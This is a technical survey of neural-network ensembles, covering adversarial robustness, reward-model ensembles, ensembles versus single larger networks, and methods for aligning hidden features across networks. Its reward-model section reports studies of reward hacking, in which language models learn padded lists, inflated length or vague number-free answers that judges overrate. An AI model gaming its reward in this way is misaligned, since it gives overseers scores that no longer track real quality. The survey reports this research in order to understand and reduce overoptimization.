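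A change to an input that is designed to fool one network often fools others too, even ones with a different design. Suppose networks A and B both classify a picture as a cat, and in each the logit for "cat" leads the logit for "dog" by 4. A change designed for A lowers its lead by 6. If it lowers B's lead by only 1, the average lead is still 0.5, so the ensemble answers "cat". If it lowers B's lead by 5, the average lead is −1.5, and the ensemble makes the same mistake as both members. An attacker who knows the whole ensemble can instead search directly for a change that lowers the average lead.

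In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) tested an ensemble of ten ResNet-18s that classify CIFAR-10 images. The ensemble was more accurate under adversarial attack than its individual members, but at the usual strength of 8 steps its accuracy still fell to about 0%. Taking the median of the logits instead of the mean did not help.

Yeo and colleagues found the same weakness in a different task, estimating the orientation of surfaces in a room. At an attack strength of 8, the error was 13.0 for one network, 13.4 for a deep ensemble and 10.4 for their ensemble with different views. A network trained on such attacks had an error of 5.5. They tested one fairly simple type of attack, so the advantage of different views might shrink against a stronger one. *Where Does the Robustness Come from?* (2020) had already concluded that ensembles that transform their inputs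 do not provide the expected protection once the attack accounts for the transformations.

### Combining predictions from intermediate layers

Fort and Lakshminarayanan also looked for diversity inside a single network. They took a trained ResNet-152 and added a small linear classifier to each hidden layer, so that every layer produced its own prediction. Image changes designed to fool the final layer barely affected the predictions from most earlier layers. For example, when the whole network classified an altered picture of a dog as a car, most of the added classifiers still classified it as a dog. Changes designed to fool an early layer's classifier also had little effect on the predictions from late layers, which suggests that a disturbance at one layer doesn't necessarily grow on its way to the output.

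They combined the layers' predictions into a "self-ensemble". A plain mean would let one very confident layer decide the answer, so they used a rule called CrossMax instead. It first subtracts each layer's highest logit from all its logits. Then, for each class, it subtracts the highest remaining value across all layers and uses the third-highest result as the class's score. Several layers must therefore score a wrong answer highly for it to win. They also gave the network each picture at four resolutions with added noise.

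A combination of three such self-ensembles correctly classified about 72% of attacked CIFAR-10 pictures and 48% of attacked CIFAR-100 pictures, without training on attacks. The CIFAR-100 result was better than that of the best published defence in a standard ranking.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, repeated the evaluation with the published code and stronger attacks:

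| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Original result, three self-ensembles | 72% | 48% |
| Published code, no attack | 89% | 64% |
| Published code, standard attacks | 62% | 48% |
| Published code, adapted attacks | 11% | 14% |

The published code produced a somewhat smaller system than the one that gave the 72% figure, so the fair comparison is between 62% and 11%. Zhang and colleagues used only 100 test pictures for each figure, but a drop this large cannot be due to chance.

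Gradient masking made the original test misleading. Most attacks search for a harmful change step by step, using the gradient, which measures how the error changes with each pixel. The random noise and the sorting in CrossMax made the gradient unreliable, so standard attacks failed even though harmful changes existed nearby. To check this, Zhang and colleagues modified the network so that every picture was guaranteed to have a misleading neighbour. The original attack found only 60% of these neighbours. When they adapted their attacks to the randomness and the combining rule, most of the apparent robustness disappeared.

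An earlier version of the re-evaluation had a bug that allowed changes ten times larger than the rules permit. Fort discovered the bug, and the figures in the table come from the corrected version.

Layers that disagree under one attack can therefore fail together under another. The self-ensemble also differs from feature averaging because it combines several predictions from one network without changing its hidden features. We cannot infer from its failure what would happen if two networks exchanged features.

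### Reward models and their shared flaws

Language models provide a test in which inputs shift towards the ensemble's mistakes without a human attacker. To make a language model more helpful, developers often ask people which of two answers they prefer. A second network, the reward model, learns to give the preferred answer a higher score. Developers then train the language model to produce high-scoring answers, or let it write $n$ answers and keep the highest-scoring one, a method called best-of-$n$. Both methods favour answers that the reward model overrates. After a while, scores may keep rising while the answers get worse, which researchers call overoptimization or reward hacking.

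Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models from the same pretrained network with different random seeds. They used a much larger reward model in place of human judgement to measure the "true" quality of each answer. They compared three ways of combining the five scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a penalty for disagreement.

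With best-of-$n$ and up to 12,500 answers per question, all three rules improved true quality by about 30% over a single reward model. When a quarter of the training labels were deliberately wrong, the improvement was about 75%, but the mean still led to overoptimization, while the two more cautious rules did not. If four models give a bad answer 1 point and the fifth gives it 9, the mean is 2.6, but the lowest score is still 1.

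When the researchers instead trained the language model on the scores, the cautious rules reduced overoptimization, but preventing it also required a small penalty for moving away from the original language model. With a single reward model, the penalty had to be 20 times as large to prevent overoptimization, which noticeably reduced quality.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less optimistic conclusion with real human preferences. They pretrained five language models from scratch with different random seeds and turned each into five reward models. All 25 were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. But when two reward models with different pretraining scored the same 16 answers, their top choices differed more than half of the time. Reward models with the same pretraining agreed more, and tended to overestimate the same answers.

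In a test on summaries of online posts, the summary selected by a single reward model beat one from the original language model 85.3% of the time. This rose to 87.3% with an ensemble of five reward models that shared their pretraining, and to 90% with five that were pretrained separately. The judge was a larger reward model trained on the same preferences, so it may have missed some of the same flaws. Ensembles also did better when judged by a language model that had not seen these preferences, but that evaluation revealed more reward hacking.

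Even the more diverse ensembles shared several flaws. After training for helpfulness, about half of the answers contained lists, compared with about 8% in the human preference data. Summaries became twice as long and copied more from the original post. When the aim was factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, since a vague statement is less likely to be wrong. All members gave these habits high scores, so taking the lowest score did not prevent them. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training had moved the answers so far from the preference data that all of the reward models were wrong in the same way.

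Disagreement between an ensemble's members cannot reveal errors they share. If three reward models each overrate an answer by 2 points, they agree, but their mean is 2 points too high. If their errors are 2, −1 and −1, they disagree, but their mean is correct. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) generalizes this by splitting any list of errors into its mean, which affects the ensemble's score, and the deviations from that mean, which are all that disagreement can show. Adding judges that make similar errors provides little new information.

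Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, describe what happens as the ensemble grows. If a language model's starting probability for an answer $y$ is $\pi_0(y)$, the best possible training against a reward $r$ gives

$$\pi(y)\propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\lambda},$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. The researchers prove that training on the mean of $n$ independently drawn reward models approaches the result of training on the average of all possible ones, with a difference that shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$. If the average is correct, a large ensemble therefore solves the problem. If it is biased, the ensemble reliably reproduces the bias.

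Suppose a language model gives a good answer, with true reward 1, and a bad answer, with true reward 0, equally often, but reward models overrate the bad one by 2 points on average. Even with an unlimited ensemble, training with $\lambda=1$ lowers the share of good answers from 50% to 27%. With a weaker penalty, $\lambda=0.5$, the share falls to 12%. Without the shared error, the shares would rise to 73% and 88%.

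Full ensembles may not be needed to get the possible gains. In *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024), one reward model with three separate final layers led to about the same true quality as three complete reward models, with much less computation. But the three final layers receive the same hidden features, so a flaw in those features affects all of them.

Using very different judges does not guarantee success either. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes training a language model to solve the school mathematics problems of GSM8K without access to the correct answers. Four language models from different developers judged each solution, and the reward was their average confidence that it was right. Accuracy improved at first and the reward was steadier than with one judge, but with longer training the reward kept rising while accuracy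 fell. One of the four judges was the model being trained, so the panel was less independent than it might seem.

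## Could one larger network do the same?

Most of the comparisons so far set an ensemble against one of its own members. This favours the ensemble, because five networks need five times as much memory and computation as one. A fairer comparison is with a single larger network that uses the same resources as the whole ensemble. Doubling the width of every layer roughly quadruples the number of weights, so one network of twice the width needs about as much memory and computation as four of the original size. Which option is better depends mostly on whether memory, computation or training data are in short supply.

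### Effective robustness

In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) tested whether ensembles have benefits under distribution shift that no single network can match. They collected 137 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and 78 trained on ImageNet. They also trained five copies of each of ten CIFAR-10 designs and three ImageNet designs, and combined the copies into ensembles of four. The shifted test sets included new pictures gathered in the same way as the originals, pictures of the same classes from another source, and artificially distorted pictures.

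Taori and colleagues had found earlier that a network's accuracy on ordinary pictures nearly determines its accuracy on shifted ones. On a graph of shifted accuracy against ordinary accuracy, networks of very different designs lie close to a single line. A model is "effectively robust" only if it lies above that line. Suppose single networks with 90% accuracy on ordinary pictures get 75% on shifted ones, and those with 94% get 82%. If an ensemble of the 90% networks gets 94% on ordinary pictures and 82% on shifted ones, it has improved on its members, but it isn't effectively robust, because a single network with 94% would do just as well on the shifted pictures.

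The ensembles lay on the same line as the single networks. When Abe and colleagues fitted a separate line to each group, the coefficients differed by at most 1%. The pattern was the same for log loss and the Brier score, and combining networks of different designs did not help. For calibration, they had to use a less common measure, because the usual calibration error on ordinary pictures hardly predicts the error on shifted ones.

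Ovadia and colleagues had found that networks with twice as many filters could not match ensembles on distorted pictures. Both results can be true if the extra filters improved accuracy on ordinary pictures less than ensembling did.

Ensembles also seem to give a warning that one network cannot, because their members can disagree. Abe and colleagues measured the uncertainty of a prediction as one minus the sum of its squared probabilities. By this measure, the ensemble's uncertainty exactly equals the members' average uncertainty plus the spread of their predictions. In the earlier cat example, networks A and B have uncertainties of 0.535 and 0.335, which average 0.435. The spread is 0.08, so the ensemble's uncertainty is 0.515.

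The members disagreed more on shifted pictures, as expected. But among pictures on which they were equally unsure on average, they disagreed by nearly the same amount on ordinary and shifted ones. Their disagreement therefore added little information, beyond their average uncertainty, about whether a picture was unfamiliar.

The researchers also compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18s with one wider network. Both had a Brier score of 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on a set of new pictures. They also improved on a single ResNet-18 for largely the same pictures, with a correlation between their gains of 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on the new pictures.

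These comparisons show that a suitable larger network can match an ensemble's accuracy, but not that it needs less compute. Abe and colleagues note that training such a network is not always straightforward, and that the choice may depend on the compute budget.

### Theory for models with fixed features

For a simplified type of model, mathematics gives a clear answer. A random-feature model computes $D$ features $\phi(\omega_i,x)$ of an input $x$, with random settings $\omega_i$ that never change. Training chooses only the weights $\theta_i$ in

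$$f(x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt D}\sum_{i=1}^{D}\theta_i\,\phi(\omega_i,x).$$

Each member of the ensemble is like a network in which only the last layer is trained. The members have different random features but the same training data.

Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, studied models with more features than training examples, which can fit every example exactly. They prove that the average of infinitely many such models makes the same predictions as one model with infinitely many features. Each model's prediction equals that of the infinitely wide model plus a random deviation that is zero on average. This deviation shrinks toward zero as you average more models or add more features to a single model.

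With a finite budget, the two options are close but not identical. For $N$ training examples and features that follow a bell curve, Dern and colleagues give the variance of one model's prediction as $c/(D-N-1)$, where $c$ does not depend on $D$. We can use this to compare $M$ models of $D$ features each with one model that has all $MD$ features:

$$\text{ensemble: }\frac{c}{M(D-N-1)}\qquad\text{one model: }\frac{c}{MD-N-1}.$$

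The single model always has the lower variance. With 100 training examples, the ensemble's variance is only 8% higher when its four models have 1,000 features each, but 77% higher when they have 200 each. Splitting the features among several models therefore raises the variance only slightly, as long as each model has many more features than there are training examples.

Ruben, Tong and colleagues (2024) prove a result in *No Free Lunch From Random Feature Ensembles* that also covers members with fewer features than examples. Their models have a ridge penalty, which discourages large weights. With the best penalty for each number of models, splitting a fixed number of features among more models always raises the expected error, because extra features reduce variance faster than extra members do when the bias is held constant. In an experiment with 1,024 features and CIFAR-10 pictures in two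 groups, the error rose as the number of models grew. However, ensembles came close to the best result over a wider range of penalties, which helps when the penalty is hard to tune precisely.

Both results apply to squared error and to members that train on the same data. Ruben and colleagues also approximate the features with random numbers drawn from a bell curve. Dern and colleagues' equivalence is exact only without a penalty and approximate with a small one. Most importantly, both results assume that the features are fixed.

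An ensemble can beat one large model when the networks learn their features. In Allen-Zhu and Li's CIFAR-100 experiment, fixed-feature models did better when trained as one large model, as the theorem suggests, but ordinary networks did better when trained separately, in line with the multi-view theory. Ruben and colleagues likewise conclude that if a deep ensemble beats a single network of the same total size with well-tuned regularization, feature learning must be responsible.

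The reversal doesn't always happen. Dern and colleagues also trained ordinary three-layer networks on 12,000 examples of California house prices. Ensembles and single networks with the same number of parameters had nearly the same error.

### Image networks with the same running cost

*When Ensembling Smaller Models is More Efficient than Single Large Models* (Kondratyuk, Tan and colleagues, 2020) compares image networks by the arithmetic operations (FLOPs) needed to classify one picture. On CIFAR-10, eight narrow networks together reached 95% accuracy with about 80 million FLOPs. A single network of the same depth but four times the width needed 150 million to reach the same accuracy.

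On ImageNet, the result depended on the size of the networks. Kondratyuk and colleagues used EfficientNets, a family of networks designed to be accurate for the amount of computation they use, which runs from the small b0 to the large b7. Ensembles of b0 networks gave less accuracy for their computation than a single b1. But an ensemble of two b3 networks was more accurate than one b4 and needed fewer FLOPs. To see overfitting more clearly, they left out some techniques for varying the training images, which may have helped the ensembles. They also used an automated search to build ensembles from different designs, but these were no better than ensembles that used only the best single design.

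*Wisdom of Committees* (2020) reports the same dependence on size and suggests that large networks have low bias but high variance, which averaging can reduce. Google Research's *Model Ensembles Are Faster Than You Think* reports that ensembles are clearly more accurate for the same compute above about 5 billion FLOPs per picture. Two B5 networks match the accuracy of one B7 with about half the FLOPs, and training an ensemble can also take much less compute.

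### Language models that run out of text

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The computation spent on pretraining grows about fourfold a year, while web text grows by only 3%. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) therefore asked in *Pre-training under infinite compute* how low the loss could go with 200 million tokens and no limit on computation.

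With so little text, training has to repeat it. Under the standard recipe, too many repetitions or too many parameters eventually made the model worse. Stronger weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step, solved this problem. With up to 30 times the usual strength, the loss kept falling as the network grew. The researchers fitted curves to their results to estimate the limit of each approach:

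| Approach with 200 million tokens | Loss per token |
|---|---|
| One network, standard recipe | 3.75 |
| One network with tuned weight decay, unlimited size | 3.43 |
| Unlimited ensemble of networks with 300 million parameters | 3.34 |
| The same, with settings chosen for the ensemble | 3.27 |
| Unlimited ensemble of networks of unlimited size | 3.17 |

Lowering the loss from 3.43 to 3.17 multiplies the typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct token by about 1.3. The limits are extrapolations, but an ensemble of just three 300-million-parameter networks had a loss below 3.43. Kim and colleagues estimate that the standard recipe would need about five times as much text to reach 3.17.

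The members of an ensemble must not be too small. Even an unlimited ensemble of networks with 150 million parameters would do worse than the best single network. Ensembles also did better when their members were trained with twice as many passes through the data and half the weight decay that worked best for a network used alone, although this made each member overfit more. Decision trees without a depth limit showed the same pattern.

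Ensembling also helped when Kim and colleagues continued training the model Llama 3.2 3B on mathematical text. After several passes over 4 billion tokens, one network averaged 35.8% on three mathematics tests and an ensemble of eight averaged 40.6%. A single network trained with the usual settings on the full 73 billion tokens averaged 39.2%.

### Follow-up studies in 2026

*A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (Yang, Miao and Bordelon, 2026) compared ensembles with single networks on the same training budget, with up to 40 passes over 100 million tokens. Ensembles of four networks had a loss 0.12 to 0.20 lower than one wider or deeper network. But the comparison used no weight decay, so the single networks were probably weaker than they could have been.

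Their theory explains why repetition favours ensembles. In a random-feature model with as many features as examples, the error that members share stays bounded during long training, while the variance between members keeps growing. Averaging $E$ members divides that variance by $E$, so an ensemble can also train for longer before its loss starts to rise. This result is compatible with the theorem by Ruben and colleagues, because the single model in their theorem has the best possible penalty, while the model here has none.

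Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, did tune weight decay for each network size and number of passes. They then worked out how best to divide a training budget among network size, passes and members. For a data set of $U$ tokens, using at least two members becomes worthwhile at about

$$C_2\approx 1.4\times10^4\times U^{1.9}\ \text{FLOPs}.$$

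For 100 million tokens, the formula puts the point where ensembling becomes worthwhile at about $2.2\times10^{19}$ FLOPs. A common recipe for training on new text makes one pass over the data, with 20 tokens per parameter. At about six FLOPs per token per parameter, that recipe would use $3\times10^{15}$ FLOPs, roughly 7,000 times less. The formula comes from data sets of 25 to 400 million tokens, so it may not hold for much larger ones.

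With $10^{20}$ FLOPs, the new recipe reached a loss below 3.20, while an earlier single-network recipe reached 3.35 at best. Better settings account for part of the gain. But even with better settings, a single network's loss eventually started rising as the budget grew, while the loss of ensembles kept falling.

Without such heavy repetition, one larger language model usually still does better than an ensemble. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) compared pairs and triples of models with single models that had the same total number of parameters or the same training budget. Most of the ensembles had a higher loss, but the gap generally shrank as the models grew.

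In one family of models, the avoidable part of the loss falls with the number of parameters $N$ as $N^{-0.246}$, while the gain from ensembling falls more slowly, as $N^{-0.152}$. If these trends continue, making the models a thousand times larger would leave 18% of the avoidable loss but 35% of the ensembling gain. At some size, ensembles would then outperform a single model with the same budget, though nobody has confirmed this with very large models. Some ensembles already did so on specialised text, such as chess games and written music.

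Sharing part of the training reduces the compute an ensemble needs but removes much of its benefit. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimate from small models that members which separate halfway through training lose about 63% of the usual disagreement. Training five such members takes as much compute as training three fully separate networks. By the variance formula, the three separate networks would achieve about 67% of the gain possible with an unlimited ensemble, and the five related ones only about 30%. *q0* (2026) reports a more encouraging result for ensembles trained with less compute. Its method uses one budget of repeated passes to produce a population of different models, and it matched a strong ensemble with far fewer passes.

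### Which budget favours which choice

An ensemble is the better choice if training data are scarce, computation is plentiful, and each member is large enough to do well alone. If there is enough new data to use up the training budget, one larger language model is usually better at the sizes tested so far. The same holds when memory is the main limit, because an ensemble has to store all its members.

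A single network is better when little compute is available to run the model. With more compute, two or three medium-sized image classifiers can use it more efficiently than one very large one.

Distillation can remove the extra computation needed to run an ensemble. Kim and colleagues generated text with an ensemble of eight language models and trained one new model on a mixture of this text and the original data. The new model had 300 million parameters, an eighth of the ensemble's total. Its loss was 3.36, compared with 3.32 for the ensemble and 3.57 for the best ordinary model of its size. An ensemble can therefore be worth training even if only one network will be run afterward.

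## Can the hidden features of different networks be averaged at all?

The ensembles compared so far combine their members' outputs. Hidden features are harder to combine because training does not determine which feature each hidden unit represents. Several methods can map one network's features to another's, but all of them leave some of the features unmatched.

### Two units in a different order

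Suppose network A has a hidden layer with only two units, where the first measures fur and the second measures wheels. The next layer computes fur minus wheels, so a positive result means "cat" and a negative result means "truck". For a picture of a cat, the features are (3, 0) and the result is 3. Network B is a copy of A with the two units swapped and their outgoing connections swapped to match. Its features for the same picture are (0, 3), and it also computes 3.

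The average of the two lists is (1.5, 1.5), which both networks turn into 0. Averaging their outputs instead would give 3, which is what each network outputs on its own. The same problem occurs for every picture: if A's features are $(f,w)$, B's are $(w,f)$, so both entries of the average are $(f+w)/2$ and their difference is zero. Although the two networks agree on every picture, both output 0 for cats and trucks alike when given the averaged features.

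The units in a 512-unit layer can be arranged in more than $10^{1166}$ orders without changing what the network computes. *Convergent Learning* (2015), an early attempt to pair up the units of separately trained networks, attributes this interchangeability to symmetry in both the network's design and its random starting weights.

### Scale, sign and rotation

The scale of a unit is also arbitrary if the layer replaces negative numbers with zero. We can multiply a unit's feature by 100 and divide its outgoing weights by 100 without changing the network's output. In a plain average, the rescaled unit would outweigh its counterpart in the other network. The same problem arises when averaging weights, and *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) corrects both order and scale before doing so. In *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and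 their Internal Representations*, Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022) worked out which changes leave a network's function intact and found signs that these changes carry over to the features networks learn.

Flipping a unit's sign is impossible in a layer that replaces negative numbers with zeros, because the unit's positive values would become zeros. But some networks use a function such as the hyperbolic tangent, where changing the sign of the input changes the sign of the output. The same feature can then be 0.8 in one network and −0.8 in another, which average to 0.

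Rotations mix several units. A rotation by 45 degrees replaces the features $f$ and $w$ with $(f-w)/\sqrt2$ and $(f+w)/\sqrt2$. No single unit measures fur any more, but all distances and angles between pictures stay the same. This freedom is complete in many embedding models, which turn each film or text into a list of numbers so that similar items get similar lists. As Maystre, Ortega Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) explain in *When Embedding Models Meet*, their training loss usually depends only on distances or dot products between lists, and rotations change neither. (The dot product multiplies two lists number by number and adds up the results.)

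Replacing negative numbers with zero breaks the rotation symmetry, since a rotated list has different negative entries. Even so, separate runs can spread the same features over their units differently. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) describes small models that represent up to 64 features with only 8, 16 or 32 units. Models with different random seeds learned many of the same features, but for almost every unit, the best match in the other model had a correlation below 0.5. Comparing single units can therefore make two networks look less alike than they are.

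### Averaging the features of one network

*Mean Embeddings with Test-Time Data Augmentation for Ensembling of Representations* (Ashukha, Atanov and Vetrov, 2021) avoids the problem by using only one network. Its method, MeTTA, randomly alters copies of a picture, for example by cropping and flipping them, runs the same network on each copy, and averages the features from the last hidden layer. Each unit has the same meaning for every copy, so the features can be averaged directly.

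A linear classifier on the features of a ResNet-50 reached 76.6% accuracy on ImageNet. Averaging over 10 copies raised this to 78.0%, and averaging over 32 copies raised it to 78.5%. The largest network in the study, a wide ResNet-152, improved from 80.5% to 81.9%.

At this layer, however, averaging features is the same as averaging logits, because only a linear map lies between them. Ashukha and colleagues note that averaging predictions over the copies works about equally well. But averaged features can also be used for other purposes, such as searching for similar pictures. The method still can't detect anything the network never learned to detect, since every copy passes through the same weights. The researchers left open the problem of how to align separately trained networks so that their features could be averaged too.

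### Reordering, rotating or stretching

To match two networks, we run both on the same pictures and write their features into two tables, $H_A$ and $H_B$, with one row per picture and one column per unit. We then look for a matrix $R$ that brings B's table as close as possible to A's:

$$\min_R\|H_BR-H_A\|^2.$$

The squared double bars stand for the sum of the squared differences over all entries. The methods differ in which matrices they allow.

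The strictest method only reorders the units. It computes how strongly each unit in A correlates with each unit in B, then finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total correlation. In the example with fur and wheels, this undoes the swap, and the average becomes (3, 0).

Orthogonal Procrustes also allows rotations and reflections, so $R^\top R=I$. A singular value decomposition splits the matrix $H_B^\top H_A$ into a rotation, a stretching along separate axes, and another rotation, written $U\Sigma V^\top$. Leaving out the stretching gives the best solution, $R=UV^\top$. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) points out that reordering is a special case of this method.

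Linear regression allows any matrix, so it can also stretch the features and change the angles between them. Each additional freedom can only reduce the error on the pictures used for fitting. But a general linear map between two layers of 512 units has 262,144 adjustable numbers, and some of them may fit accidental details of those pictures.

### When is there a good rotation?

Maystre and colleagues prove that two sets of features have a good rotation between them if their dot products are nearly the same. Let $x_i$ and $y_i$ be the lists of $D$ numbers that two networks produce for item $i$. If the dot products $x_i\cdot x_j$ and $y_i\cdot y_j$ differ by at most $\delta$ (as a root mean square over all pairs of items), then the best rotation $R$ satisfies

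$$\operatorname{mean}_i\|Rx_i-y_i\|^2\le\sqrt{2D}\,\delta.$$

This holds for any number of items, and for some sets of features the error is exactly as large as the bound allows.

With $D=512$ and $\delta=0.01$, the bound is 0.32. If all lists have length 1, the squared distance between two unrelated ones is about 2, so this is a fairly good match. However, $\delta=0.01$ requires the dot products to agree much better than they would by chance. Random lists of 512 numbers are nearly perpendicular, so all their dot products are close to zero. Even two unrelated sets would therefore have $\delta\approx0.06$, for which the bound is 2 and guarantees nothing.

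Maystre and colleagues tested rotations on a film recommendation model, retrained each month on the latest six months of ratings. Without matching, lists from a new version were useless for finding similar films among lists from an old one. A rotation worked better for this than all the alternatives, including a general linear map. It also beat the linear map at predicting a film's genre, but methods that changed the training did better still.

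### A shared space for many networks

With more than two networks, we could translate all of them into the coordinates of one, but the result would depend on which one we chose. Saha, He and Khosla (2026), in *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations*, find a common average instead:

1. Add zeros to the shorter feature lists so that all networks have lists of equal length.
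2. Average the tables of all networks to get a first template.
3. Rotate each network's table to fit the template as closely as possible.
4. Average the rotated tables to get a new template, and repeat from step 3 until it hardly changes.

The first template is poor because it averages unmatched features, but each round improves the fit. The procedure may stop at a solution that isn't the best one. After averaging features in this space, we would apply the inverse of A's rotation to the average before continuing in network A.

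Saha and colleagues tested the shared space on 21 image classifiers of different designs. They took one network's features for a picture and looked for the nearest features from another network among 5,000 new pictures. The nearest ones belonged to the same picture 64% to 87% of the time, depending on the network, compared with 0.02% by chance. But the correlation between matched features was only 0.35 to 0.53. Finding the right picture only requires its features to be closer than those of the other pictures, which is much easier than making the two networks' features nearly equal.

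If two matched features each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.5, their average has a variance of 0.75 by the earlier variance formula. Some of what the features contain has cancelled out, and the lost part could be noise or useful information that only one network had.

How well the features match also depends on the picture. The match was closest on clear, typical pictures and weakest on cluttered, ambiguous or unusual ones. It was also weaker when the networks gave different labels, so features match worst on the pictures where combining networks would help most.

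### Comparing with reference examples

*Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication* (2022) describes a way to avoid fitting a map. It replaces each input's features with their similarities to the features of fixed reference inputs, called anchors. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two lists of features.

Suppose the anchors are pictures of a cat and a truck, with features (3, 0) and (0, 2) in network A. A new picture of a cat on a truck has features (4, 3), so its cosines with the anchors are 0.8 and 0.6. In network B, which has the units swapped, the features of the three pictures are (0, 3), (2, 0) and (3, 4), and the cosines are still 0.8 and 0.6. Applying the same rotation to all three pictures' features would also leave the cosines unchanged.

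The number of anchors sets the length of the new lists, so the networks don't need the same number of units. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (Maiorca, 2026), a doctoral thesis by one of the method's developers, gives the example of one network that describes a Persian cat with 512 numbers and another that uses 2,048. But cosines discard the overall magnitude of the features, and the result depends on the choice of anchors. The later layers must also be trained on these similarities, because layers trained on ordinary features can't use them.

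### Stitching layers and two ways to train them

A stitching layer connects one network's early layers to a second network's later layers, which need no retraining. Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021), in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, compared two ways of finding this layer. Direct matching uses linear regression to reproduce the second network's features from the first's. Task loss matching keeps both networks fixed and trains the stitching layer so that the combined network gives the right final output.

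For pairs of ResNet-20s trained on CIFAR-10 from different random starts, task loss matching nearly preserved the second network's accuracy at most layers and kept about 80% of it at the worst layer. Direct matching worked well at some layers but failed badly at others. Without any translation, the average cross-entropy between the stitched network's output and the second network's was 4.69, worse than the 2.30 from giving all ten classes equal probability.

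Balogh and Jelasity (2024) argue in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* that the high accuracy of task loss matching can be misleading. They trained ten ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 and tested whether each method rated a layer as most similar to the corresponding layer in another network. Measuring similarity by how closely direct matching reproduced the features gave the right layer 92.5% of the time, compared with 35.3% for stitched accuracy after task loss matching. Even within a single network, task loss matching often rated a layer as more similar to another layer than to itself.

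Their explanation is that task loss matching creates features unlike any that the later layers normally receive but that still lead to the right answer. The average of genuine features and such artificial ones may not work in either network. Direct matching is better suited to averaging because it is meant to make the two lists of features nearly equal, which would put their average close to both. The stitching layers that Guijt and colleagues use before averaging therefore have to produce features close to the ones they will be averaged with, as well as give good results on their own.

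### How much remains unmatched?

In *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*, Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) measured the error that remains after matching pairs of separately trained networks. They divided the average distance between matched features by the largest distance between the features of any two inputs.

| Networks | Reordering | Rotation and common scaling | Any linear map |
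|---|---|---|---|
| Two small language models (Pythia-160M) | 21.9% | 15.0% | 13.1% |
| Masked autoencoders, first pair | 19.7% | 10.9% | 3.6% |
| Masked autoencoders, second pair | 21.8% | 10.4% | 4.8% |
| Two image classifiers (ResNet-18) | 38.2% | 20.6% | 17.5% |

Masked autoencoders learn to fill in missing parts of a picture. For the language models and classifiers, the features came from the last hidden layer. An error of 20.6% is larger than it looks, because most inputs are much closer together than the two furthest apart. The researchers also fitted and tested the maps on the same data, which the networks had seen in training, so errors on new inputs would probably be higher.

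They also prove that hidden features must match up to a rotation, reflection and shift, with a limited error, if perfectly trained networks all give the same outputs. The maximum error is

$$\epsilon=c_D\sqrt{2L+L^2}\,\Delta,$$

where the later layers stretch or shrink small distances by a factor of at most $1+L$, and $c_D$ and $\Delta$ are constants that do not depend on the network. If the later layers preserve distances exactly, $L$ is zero and so is the error. But the limit grows quickly, since the square root is already 0.46 for $L=0.1$. A good classifier gives nearly the same output for very different pictures of cats, so its later layers shrink many distances a lot. The theorem therefore promises little for such networks, and the ResNet-18s did have the largest errors after rotation.

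### Does depth help or hurt?

In *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*, Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025) matched the features of image networks with the same design, layer by layer. The features agreed most in the earliest layers, which detect simple things such as edges and contrasts, and less in deeper layers. Rotating one network's features matched them to another's almost as well as a general linear map did, while just reordering them worked less well.

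Reordering still worked much better than chance, which suggests that individual units often have similar meanings in separate runs. To check this, Kapoor and colleagues randomly rotated one network's features and tried to match the units again. The highest correlation for any layer fell from 0.72 to 0.58 in ResNet-18 and from 0.80 to 0.56 in VGG19, another common design. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that single units must correspond, apart from their scale, if the task is hard enough and a linear map with offsets already matches the networks at two adjacent layers.

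Nearly all of the agreement between the image networks appeared during the first pass through the training data, well before accuracy levelled off. On unfamiliar kinds of pictures, the early layers still agreed closely, but the deeper ones diverged, especially under stronger distribution shifts. A stitching layer fitted deep in the network on ordinary pictures may therefore stop working when the ensemble is used on unfamiliar ones.

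However, agreement sometimes rises with depth. *Shared Representational Geometry Across Neural Networks* (2018) reports that in simple image networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, rotations into a shared space explained more of the variation in deep layers than in early ones.

Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026) also found, in *Five Architectures, One Shared Space*, that language models from different developers agreed best in layers near the end. They compared five models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, including Mamba, whose design differs fundamentally from the other four. They averaged each model's features over all tokens of a text, reduced them to 100 numbers, and rotated the features of all five models into one space with a procedure much like barycentric alignment. They then tested how often a text's features in one model could be used to find the same text in another model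 among 32 new texts, where chance gives 3%.

| Layer | Shared space | Separate linear map for each pair |
|---|---|---|
| Middle layers (25% to 75% of the depth) | 26% to 40% | 56% to 67% |
| Final layer | 91% to 93% | 82% to 85% |

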